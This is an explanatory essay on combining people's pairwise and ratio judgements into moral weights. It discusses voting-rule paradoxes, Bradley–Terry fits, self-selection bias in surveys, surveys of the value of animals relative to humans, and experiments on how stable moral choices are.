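Majority voting on each pair can break the rule against circles, even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one.

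A scale of moral weights gives each item a number, so it compares every pair and its rankings cannot form a cycle. It must therefore break one of the other conditions, and in practice it breaks independence. Peitler and Schlag think this is the right condition to give up. They borrow an example from the economist David Pearce, in which four of five children prefer option X to option Y because X gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers Y, which would cure an illness that kills that child under X. The rankings alone seem to favour X. To see that Y is better, one has to know how the gap between X and Y compares with other gaps in the children's lives, and independence rules out using that information.

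### A pooled fit is a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each item by how often people prefer it to the other items. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks items in the same order, even when the "noise" in those answers is really disagreement. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for each item.

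The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A won more often than B, but the fit gave A a score no higher than B's. A's predicted chance of beating any third item would then be no better than B's, and its predicted chance of beating B would be at most one half. The model would therefore predict no more wins for A than for B, which contradicts the actual results, so A must have the higher score. This conclusion holds even with a prior that pulls scores towards zero, and even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe how anyone chooses.

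Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the result with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Counting how many people prefer each colour to each of the others gives:

| Colour | Over red | Over green | Over blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

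Red comes first in the pooled ranking, although three of the five people ranked blue first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same votes gives red a strength of about 4.7, blue 3.5 and green 1. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people will choose red over blue, but 60% chose blue over red.

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green, which is nobody's favourite, puts red ahead of blue, so a surveyor's choice of items partly determines the result.

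This isn't obviously a fault, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat it as one. The three people who prefer blue rank red second, while the two who prefer red rank blue last. If an extra place in the ranking stands for a large difference in value, red is the better compromise. But the rankings don't show whether it does, because someone who thinks green and blue are almost equally good still has to put one of them last.

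Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average have the same spread and shape for every item, and a person's deviation on one item is unrelated to their deviation on another. Moral outcomes are unlikely to meet these conditions. People probably disagree far more about a caged hen than about a broken leg, and those who give hens a high weight tend to give pigs a high weight too.

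### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

Suppose a policy would benefit 80 of 100 people by 1 unit each and cost the other 20 people 10 units each. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the policy does more harm than good. If everyone votes for their own interest, 80% choose the policy, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it 1.39 above doing nothing. In this example of majority bias, the gap would be the same whether the 20 lost a tenth of a unit each or a thousand units, even though the average turns negative once they lose more than 4 units each.

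Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These wealthier customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a minor annoyance but deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

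Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from binary comparisons, even with unlimited answers. Their proof uses two cases in which option A is worth 0 to everybody. In the first, option B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average, by 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse on average, by 1. People split evenly between A and B in both cases, so their answers can't show which option is better on average.

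A pooled fit can also fail when the majority is right about every pair. In another of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2. Another 30% value A at 0, B at 3 and C at 2, and the remaining 10% value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority agrees with that order on every pair. But A beats B and C by only 60 to 40, while B beats C by 90 to 10, so B has the highest Borda count and comes first in the pooled fit.

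A Borda count replaces each person's values with places in that person's own ranking before averaging. If someone values one item a thousand times as much as the next, the two items end up just one place apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In all of these cases, people answer according to their own interests. Respondents who judge on behalf of everyone, as Nyborg's "politicians" do, would take the 20 losers into account and vote the policy down. So majority bias is worst when people report their own interests, and it may be mild when they make careful judgements about the whole group. Hens can't vote, so comparisons that involve them depend entirely on how well people judge on their behalf.

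### When a scale contradicts everyone

A pooled fit with a separate score for each item never reverses a unanimous preference, as long as everyone compares every pair. If everyone ranks A above B, then anyone who ranks B above a third item also ranks A above it, so A wins more comparisons than B and gets the higher score.

This guarantee no longer holds when analysts calculate the scores from features of the items. They might do this to value outcomes that nobody has compared, for example by scoring harms from their duration and intensity. Ge and colleagues studied linear scores, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit, along with a wide class of similar methods, can reverse a preference that every respondent shares. The Bradley–Terry fit can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when some linear score would reproduce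 it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example in which fitted weights contradict the ranking of the only respondent. Suppose she thinks a unit of pain relief is worth two units of income. Programme A provides 1 unit of income, Programme B does nothing, and Programme C reduces income by 0.01 units and relieves 0.01 units of pain. She ranks A first, then C, then B. Suppose also that the overall size of the two weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is fixed at 1. Most of the improvement in fit comes from A's large advantage in income, so income gets a weight of about 1 and pain relief about 0.004. C then scores slightly below B, although she prefers C.

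With several respondents, disagreement limits the total size of the model's weights, even if no one sets a limit. Large weights make the model's predictions confident, and confident predictions increase the training loss whenever respondents contradict each other. Training therefore keeps the weights small and uses them to fit big, frequent differences, so the model may get a small difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it.

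Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of fixed width with limits on their weights. For linear scores, and under further assumptions, they show that the pooled scores respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the items in each pair are equally far apart, but can still contradict majority preferences. It is hard to see how a surveyor could meet those conditions with real moral outcomes, which don't come in every combination of features.

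In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) let each item's score depart from the formula and looked for the smallest total departure that would satisfy both conditions. These corrections exist only for items already in the data, so they also developed a method that penalizes the formula itself for its mistakes. On a real dataset, the resulting formula violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit, which still leaves most of the violations in place.

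This problem doesn't arise in projects that give every item its own score, but it matters for anyone who wants to extend a scale to outcomes that people didn't compare.

### Voting strategically

Under a Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences, and a pooled fit has the same weakness. In the colour example, the three people who prefer blue lose if they answer honestly. If two of them still rank blue first but pretend to like red least, red's score falls from 7 to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with its original 6. A respondent who wants more money for farmed animals could similarly claim that every rival cause matters less than a headache.

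Ratio questions can make this worse. If the analyst takes the mean, one person can move the result as far as they like by naming a big enough number. A median is much harder to move this way, since someone whose honest answer is already above the median can't raise it by answering higher.

### Rules that follow the majority

The Copeland rule ranks items by how many others each one beats by majority vote. Blue beats both red and green, red beats only green, and green beats nothing, so the order is blue, red, green. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes on pairs, and it gives the same order. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) develops smooth approximations to both rules that a computer can fit much as it fits the Bradley–Terry model, so an analyst no longer has to use a Borda count for convenience.

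These rules protect majorities, but in the case of the policy with 20 losers, the minority needs protection. Copeland also ignores the size of a majority, so 51% counts the same as 99%. It gives only whole-number scores, here 2, 1 and 0, which can't be used as moral weights. Ge and colleagues found that when scores must be linear in features, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority can reverse a unanimous preference. They fixed this with a version of Copeland that places items one position at a time and excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous vote.

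Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which assign each option a probability of selection. Blue gets a probability of 1 among the five people, and each colour gets one third in the circle of Ana, Bob and Carla. This is an attractive way to choose a single option when people are deadlocked, but it is less useful for valuing outcomes, because a probability of zero for red does not mean that red is worthless.

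### Putting people on a common scale

Accounting for how much is at stake for each person requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and ratio answers don't determine how to do this. Suppose one respondent thinks a child's death is as bad as 10 doublings of a poor person's consumption are good, and another says 1,000. The average is 505 doublings. If the unit is a child's death instead, the same two people value a doubling at 0.1 and 0.001 of a death. The average is 0.0505, which makes a death equivalent to about 20 doublings.

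The respondents' answers are the same whichever anchor is used. Fixing consumption at 1 for both treats them as caring equally about consumption, so the second seems to care much more about deaths than the first does. Fixing a death at 1 instead makes the first seem to care much more about consumption than the second does. A geometric mean gives a ratio of 100 with either anchor, which is a good reason to prefer it when nobody can justify one anchor over the other.

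Another solution is to give each person's values the same range. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds up the results. Peitler and Schlag relax Arrow's restrictions on information slightly and show that this rule then follows from a few conditions, including rationality, unanimity and equal treatment. Mehestan, an algorithm for online platforms, adapts rescaling to contributors who have rated different items.

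The weakness of this rule is that the result depends on which options define the range. In Pearce's example, if only X and Y count, X scores 1 and Y scores 0 for each of the first four children, and the scores are reversed for the fifth. X wins by 4 to 1, and the fifth child dies so that the other four can each have a toy. But if the range also includes the possibility that any of the children might die, and losing one toy is a thousandth of the distance between death and the best outcome, Y scores 0.999 for each of the five. Y then beats X by 4.995 to 4.

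The range of outcomes compared should include everything that could plausibly happen to people, even outcomes that aren't among the current options, because if a survey compares only mild harms, rescaling will stretch them to fill the whole scale. Giving everyone the same range also treats people as if they all had equally much at stake across the list, so a person who barely cares about any of the items gets as much influence as one whose life depends on them. If each person's least important item is set to 0, the scale also loses its meaningful zero, unless "nothing happens" is on the list and is everyone's least important item.

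### Medians, means and midpoints

Some methods choose the number closest to people's stated answers. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) groups several of these into one family. For each candidate result, each person's distance from it is raised to a power *p* and multiplied by that person's weight, and these values are added up. The result with the smallest total is chosen. With *p* = 1 this is a median, and with *p* = 2 an ordinary weighted mean. As *p* grows, large distances dominate the total. At infinity, only the largest distance matters, so the result is the midpoint between the two most extreme answers.

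One application of the method used survey data from 34 European countries. Among other numbers, it combined the share of people in each country who consider religion important, as a measure of how far the country prefers religiosity to permissiveness. With equal weights for all countries, the result rose from 0.504 at *p* = 1 to 0.580 at *p* = infinity. With weights based on population, it started lower, at 0.444, because large countries such as Germany and France are less religious, but it ended at the same 0.580. That value is the midpoint between Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, and neither the population weights nor the answers of the other 32 countries affect it. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) shows the same drift in a plot of 25 invented people, where the result moves from the middle of the main cluster towards a few outliers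 as *p* increases.

Both papers call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = infinity egalitarian. These names are a little misleading. "Utilitarian" suggests maximizing people's welfare, but the method minimizes their distance from the result. "Egalitarian" suggests helping the worst off, but being far from the consensus doesn't make someone badly off.

The choice of pooling method can change a funding decision. Suppose five respondents value a child's death at 20, 60, 100, 200 and 2,000 doublings of consumption, and all value correcting a clubfoot at 30. In GiveWell's $10,000 example, malaria treatment overtakes clubfoot treatment once a death is worth more than 120 doublings.

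| Rule | Weight of a death | Ranks first | Weight if the highest answer is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | Clubfoot | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 137 | Malaria | 217 |
| Mean | 476 | Malaria | 4,076 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 1,010 | Malaria | 10,010 |

The last column shows how much influence each rule gives to one person who has a strong view or exaggerates. No rule can distinguish a strong view from an exaggerated one. The geometric mean seems a reasonable compromise for ratio answers, but unlike the median, it can't handle an answer of zero.

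### Multiplying instead of adding

The Nash product multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, so it favours options that leave nobody far behind. It doesn't require a common unit, because multiplying all of one person's gains by ten multiplies every option's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking can depend on the starting point from which gains are measured. Suppose 80 people gain 1 unit each and 20 lose 3 each. The change raises the Nash product if everyone was 11 units above the starting point, but lowers it if everyone was 4 units above. One person with no gain can also block an option, however good it is for everyone else, because the product is then zero.

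Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find this rule more acceptable than a simple sum. They asked online participants in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. One scenario listed how many dollars each proposal would take off the cost of a medical visit:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
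|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the Nash product favours the third. In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash product's option in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's option in 37. Guessing would have given 72 for each. Among other participants, who saw charts of the proposals, 145 to 165 of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 24 to 38 matched the sum, depending on the type of chart. Participants still preferred the Nash product's option when the chart gave the largest area to the option with the largest sum. They also preferred the Nash product to a rule that looks only at the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

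The result with charts is strong, but the result without them is less secure. In scenarios where the sum and the product agreed, participants without charts chose the option that both rules favoured in only 56 of 132 answers. Guessing would have produced about 44, so many of them may not have followed the numbers. The phrase "best compromise" may also have steered people towards an even split. Asking which proposal does the most good might have given a different result.

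The sum and product rules also give the same answer most of the time. Their answers differed in 0.8% of all the scenarios that Moore and colleagues could build from the values 1, 51 and 101, in 15% of cases in a large dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars.

The experiment matters most when the weights get their authority from the people who hold them. If the weights are instead meant to estimate a truth, a formula's popularity is not evidence that its estimates are good.

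### Reporting the spread

An analyst can also leave the disagreement unresolved and publish a distribution of values for each item. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a mean and a variance for each item instead of a single score. They tested this on simulated items with true average values between 0 and 1. Everyone agreed about items worth less than 0.8. Above that, half of the people valued an item at twice its average and the other half valued it at zero. In this test, an ordinary pooled fit ranks items by Borda count, which places a divisive item with an average value of 0.9 level with an uncontroversial item worth about 0.4. The new method correctly gave the divisive items a wide spread. If moral disagreement about animals is like this, a pooled scale will rank controversial animals too low.

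The method also measures how much of the variation in value comes from the items rather than from something missing in the data. On comparisons of chatbot replies, this measure was 0.89 when all the answers concerned helpfulness and 0.77 when they all concerned harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two kinds without labels, it fell to 0.53. An analyst could treat such a drop as a warning that one scale is covering two different questions.

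The variances still come from anonymous binary comparisons, so they depend on the shape the analyst assumes for the distribution. The analyst still can't distinguish the case where B is worth 3 or −1 from the case where it is worth 1 or −3. It is safer to ask some ratio questions, record who gave each answer, and fit a scale for each person or group. This takes many more answers per person, and a funder who has to choose one programme must still combine the results, but the funder can see what the choice depends on. In the example with five respondents, three people's own weights put clubfoot treatment first and two people's put malaria treatment first, which a single weight of 100 or 137 would conceal.

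## How the choice of respondents and questions biases the scale

Even a fair rule for combining answers gives a biased scale if the wrong people answered, or if the questions covered some items more than others. Collecting more answers in the same way makes the scale more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### Why more answers don't cure self-selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the gap between the average answer of the people who took part in a survey and the average for the whole population. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, sets it out, each person in the population has two numbers. G is 1 if the person would choose A over B, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the person took part, and 0 otherwise. The average of G among participants equals the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the population average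 of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by *f*, the share of the population who took part. Writing the covariance in terms of a correlation gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any survey in which people answer truthfully.

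A simple random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about σ/√*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of randomly chosen people who would do as well as the self-selected ones:

effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

Suppose 2.3 million of the world's 5.5 billion adults (*f* ≈ 0.0004) compare A with B on a website, and ρ is 0.005. Their answers estimate the worldwide split about as accurately as 17 answers from a random sample would. If the world's adults are evenly split, about 62% of the participants will choose A. A Bradley–Terry fit would then put A 0.5 above B, with a 95% interval of ±0.003, although the true gap is zero. Meng calls this false precision in large samples the big data paradox.

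A correlation (ρ) of 0.005 is large for a survey that hardly anyone answers. In this example, ρ would be only 0.02 even if every participant favoured A, and a ρ of 0.005 means that people who favour A are 65% more likely to take part than people who favour B.

Meng's example uses a correlation of the same size, which he estimated from a large survey that included too few Trump voters before the 2016 US presidential election. With about 230 million eligible voters, 2.3 million answers are worth about 400 random ones. The worldwide website's figure is 17 rather than 400 because ρ is held fixed while the population grows, which is a strong assumption. In the US case, a ρ of 0.005 means only that one side is about 10% likelier to respond. If the worldwide website had the same 10% difference in response rates, its answers would also be worth about 400 random ones.

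It is easier to think about how much more likely one side is to respond than the other. The table below assumes that the population is evenly split and that only a small fraction responds.

| How much likelier A's supporters are to take part | Participants who choose A | Worth this many random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 40,000 |
| 10% | 52.4% | 440 |
| 65% | 62% | 17 |
| 100% (twice as likely) | 67% | 9 |

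The number of participants hardly matters once it is well above the figure in the last column.

It is hard to know which row describes a website for moral comparisons. We can't estimate ρ from the answers alone, because they all come from people who took part. Meng could estimate it only because the election later provided the actual vote counts, and nobody has a similar count of the world's opinions about battery cages.

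### A test with vaccine surveys

Vaccination is a rare case where survey answers can be checked, because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures for the share of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. One survey invited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 answers a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 per round. The third, a poll by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000, but it recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access.

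In mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the official figure by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and the small poll by about 4. The small poll's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and were centred on the wrong number. In April, its 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

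Surveys elsewhere had similar problems. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in a survey with about 25,000 responses a week, and 14 points in one with about 2,700. The study's preprint (2023) estimated their effective sample sizes at 2 and 9, respectively. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination figures for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 of the surveys differed significantly from the official figure.

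In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two statisticians who helped run the Facebook survey, accepted that its estimates were too high but disputed the conclusion. They replied that they had designed the survey to track changes and compare places. By early May, the rank correlation between its state estimates and the official figures had reached 0.8, where 1 means the same order. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately.

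This defence partly carries over to moral weights. If self-selection raises every animal's score by the same amount, the order of the animals and the gaps between them will still be right. But the gap between animals and people will be wrong, and a funder choosing between helping hens and helping children needs to know that gap.

### Reweighting the sample

Post-stratification is the usual correction for an unrepresentative sample. It reweights groups of respondents to match their shares of the population, in five steps:

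1. **Choose the groups.** The analyst needs to know each group's share of the population, usually from a census. Here the groups are men and women, each half of the population.
2. **Find the answers within each group.** Suppose 73% of respondents are men, 60% of whom choose A over B, and 27% are women, 80% of whom choose A. The raw share for A is 65%.
3. **Calculate the weights.** Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A man's answer counts 50/73, or 0.68, and a woman's 50/27, or 1.85.
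4. **Add up the weighted answers.** A's share rises to 70%.
5. **Fit the scale again.** The Bradley–Terry gap between A and B grows by a third, from 0.64 to 0.85.

The correction makes the result somewhat less precise, because it depends heavily on a small number of women. In this example, 1,000 weighted answers give about the same precision as 790 unweighted answers from a balanced sample.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose instead that, among both men and women, those who favour A are twice as likely to take part. Then 67% of all women and 43% of all men favour A, and the true overall share is 55%. The raw figure was about ten points too high, and reweighting raised it by another five. The true Bradley–Terry gap is 0.19, less than a quarter of the gap calculated from the reweighted share.

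Something like this probably happened in the vaccine surveys. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and even after its other adjustments, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight by both, but Bradley and colleagues still found its estimate more than ten points too high in late May.

Finer groups help only if they capture the traits that affect both whether people take part and how they answer. For a website about moral weights, one such trait might be how much people already care about animals or global poverty, which no census records. Analysts can instead estimate each person's chance of taking part and weight their answers by its inverse, but Meng warns that the results are extremely sensitive to errors in these estimates. If someone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking part and the analyst estimates it at 1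 in 100,000, that person's answers count ten times as much as they should.

The analyst must also choose which population the scale should represent. A charity could weight its survey to match its donors, the adults in its country, or the families it serves, and each choice could give different moral weights.

### Which pairs people see

The choice of questions can bias a scale even when the respondents are perfectly representative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled fit ranks items by Borda count, but their proof assumes that surveyors draw pairs uniformly at random. If surveyors show some pairs more often than others, the ranking can change even though nobody has changed their mind.

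Suppose 100 people compare a hen's year in a battery cage, a broken leg and a migraine. Sixty think the cage is the worst of the three, and the other 40 think it is the least bad. Seventy-five think the leg is worse than the migraine. If everyone compares each pair once, the totals are:

| Harm | Called worse than the other of these two | Called worse than the migraine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
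| Cage | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Leg | 40 | 75 | 115 |

The cage therefore ranks first in the pooled fit. If the surveyors ask each question about the migraine twice, the totals become 180 for the cage and 190 for the leg, so the leg ranks first.

This reversal depends on respondents having different values. If they all shared the same values and their answers differed only through the random error that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, asking some questions more often would make some scores more precise than others but would not bias any of them.

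Near-duplicate items can have the same effect. Suppose the surveyors ask each question once but add a severe headache to the list, and people judge it against the cage and the leg exactly as they judge the migraine. The totals are again 180 and 190, so adding a near-copy of the migraine reverses the order of the cage and the leg. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) studied how such "clones" distort the pooled fits used to train chatbots. They proposed a weighted fit that gives less influence to items that closely resemble others. Their theory assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, and they do not claim to know how common clones are in practice.

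A list of moral outcomes seems likely to contain clones. A list based on a medical handbook, for example, could contain dozens of similar illnesses and one entry for caged hens. In the example above, adding more illnesses like the migraine would push the hen further below the broken leg, because people disagree sharply about the hen and mostly agree about the leg.

Respondents can also bias the scale through their choice of which pairs to answer. On a website where visitors can choose or skip questions, each item has its own self-selected group of respondents. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) gives the example of a survey in which 95% of people think that no number of lobsters could equal one human. If the analyst drops those answers, the median for lobsters comes from the 5% who value them most, while the median for chimpanzees may reflect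 a much broader group.

### How many cows equal one person?

A series of surveys that began in 2019 shows how much these choices can matter. Scott Alexander, of the blog Slate Star Codex, asked Tumblr users how many of each of several animals were equal in moral value to one human. Fifty people who believed that animals have moral value replied. *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) reported that their median answers roughly matched how many of each animal it takes to equal one human's cortical neurons. For cows, the median answer was 50, and the number based on neurons was about 53. Alexander thought this added "at least a little credibility" to intuitive judgements.

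A reader called Tibbar then put the question to 263 workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and got a median of 3 cows. Alexander partly withdrew the claim in *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*. Most of the Tumblr users had thought about animal ethics before, whereas some of the workers, whom Tibbar had paid three cents each, seemed to have typed the same number for every animal to finish quickly. In a later round with better pay and mostly American workers, the median after about 50 answers was 10 cows. Workers in India, where many Hindus regard cows as sacred, seemed to give lower numbers, but Tibbar had not asked the first group where they lived.

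Sleegers and Moss, of Rethink Priorities, ran a third survey, with 526 US workers on Mechanical Turk. They told people to write "no number" if they thought no number of a given animal could equal a human. The table shows their recalculated medians for all three surveys, first with "no number" answers counted as larger than any number and then without them. Tibbar's survey had so few of these answers that they make no difference.

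| Animals equal to one human | Alexander, all answers | Alexander, no refusals | Tibbar | Rethink Priorities, all answers | Rethink Priorities, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobsters | 4,000 | 405 | 100 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chickens | 500 | 178 | 40 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cows | 50 | 45 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Pigs | 35 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Elephants | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

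Alexander told respondents to leave a question blank or enter 99999 if an animal "doesn't work this way", but Tibbar did not. The third survey's medians are broadly similar to Alexander's when refusals are included and close to Tibbar's when they are excluded. Alexander concluded in *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* that one could get either set of numbers depending on how refusals were treated.

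This explanation seems incomplete. Even without refusals, the Tumblr users equated a human with 45 cows, while the two groups of workers said 3 and 6, so it probably also mattered who answered. Since 42% of the Tumblr users were vegetarians, an analyst guessing the direction of the bias from the sample's make-up would have wrongly expected them to value animals more than the workers did.

The medians also don't show how much people disagreed. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the answer for chickens was 100 at the 40th percentile, 1,000 at the median and 10,000 at the 60th. If self-selection shifted the sample by ten percentage points, about the typical error in the German vaccine surveys, a chicken's weight could rise or fall tenfold.

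People's views of animals relative to each other seem more stable than their views of animals relative to humans. Dividing the medians in each column gives between 4 and 20 chickens per cow, a fivefold range, while the number of cows per human varies by a factor of 17. A survey like this might help a funder choose between programmes for chickens and cows, but it gives little guidance on how to divide money between animals and people.

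### Those who cannot answer

Animals, infants and people who don't exist yet can't answer surveys, so someone else has to answer on their behalf. Post-stratification can't correct for their absence, because it weights each group's answers by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which for them is zero.

Meng's identity concerns who answers and assumes that the recorded answers are right, so it doesn't separate self-selection from errors in the answers themselves. Parents who answer for a baby may misjudge how much an illness hurts, and adults can't correct them from memories of their own infancy. Also, everyone who responds to a survey about the value of preventing infant deaths has survived infancy.

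Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose 70% of respondents prefer programme A to programme B, but 30% of the people affected are too young to answer. A's true share is then between 49%, if all of those children would have preferred B, and 79%, if they would all have preferred A. So even a clear majority among those who can answer may not be a majority of those affected. The calculation is of little use for future people, because they may greatly outnumber everyone alive today, and the range would then run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

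Estimating missing answers makes even less sense for hens, because a hen has no opinion on whether a year in a cage is worse than a child's broken leg. People lack evidence about how bad the cage is for the hen. Better evidence could improve the answers they give on the hen's behalf, but it wouldn't give the hen a say, which matters if the answers are supposed to work like votes.

If a project reserves a fixed share of the total weight for people who answer on behalf of animals or infants, whoever sets that share decides in advance how much animals and infants count, which is a large part of what the survey is meant to measure.

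## Experiments on the consistency of individual comparisons

Most surveys ask each question once and take the answer as the respondent's view. If the same person would answer differently a week later, some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individual inconsistency. Researchers have tested for this by asking people to make the same choice again, and by checking whether their ratios multiply correctly. For example, someone who values A at twice B and B at three times C should value A at six times C.

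### The same choice, asked again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiments, in which people recruited online chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards, and obesity. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the positions of the patients and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. The analysis covers the 52 of the 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

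Each person's stability on a pair is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%.

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 7.5 seconds |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 7.5 seconds |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 7.8 seconds |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 9.8 seconds |
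| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.6 seconds |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 8.8 seconds |

Only 5 of the 52 people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. On the second hard pair, 15 people chose the same patient every time, while 8 chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time. If someone flipped a coin for all 20 answers, the patient they chose more often would get about 59% of them on average.

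Even with a stability of 86%, two of a person's answers to that pair, picked at random, would differ about a fifth of the time, judging by the average and spread of the scores.

In the smaller study, which had 19 people and simpler patients, responses to the pairs meant to be hard were 90 to 95% stable. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgments on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

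In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar rates. They described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes and child dependants, and again repeated six pairs twice per session. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

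Many participants dropped out during each experiment. In the follow-up, only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. The participants who stayed may be more careful than the average survey respondent, so responses to a one-off survey could be noisier than theirs.

### Why people change their answers

Carelessness probably isn't why people changed their answers. On the second hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. Excluding all answers that took less than nine seconds didn't make the rest more stable. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time.

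How close the two patients in a pair are explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which gave every feature a weight, and then calculated how far apart the two patients were on that person's own scale. On hard pairs, people's choices were less stable when the patients were closer together (the correlation between distance and stability was 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern, and that people who took more features into account made less stable choices.

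The correlation of 0.43 is partly reassuring, since the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people waver most between items of similar value. But it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in stability unexplained.

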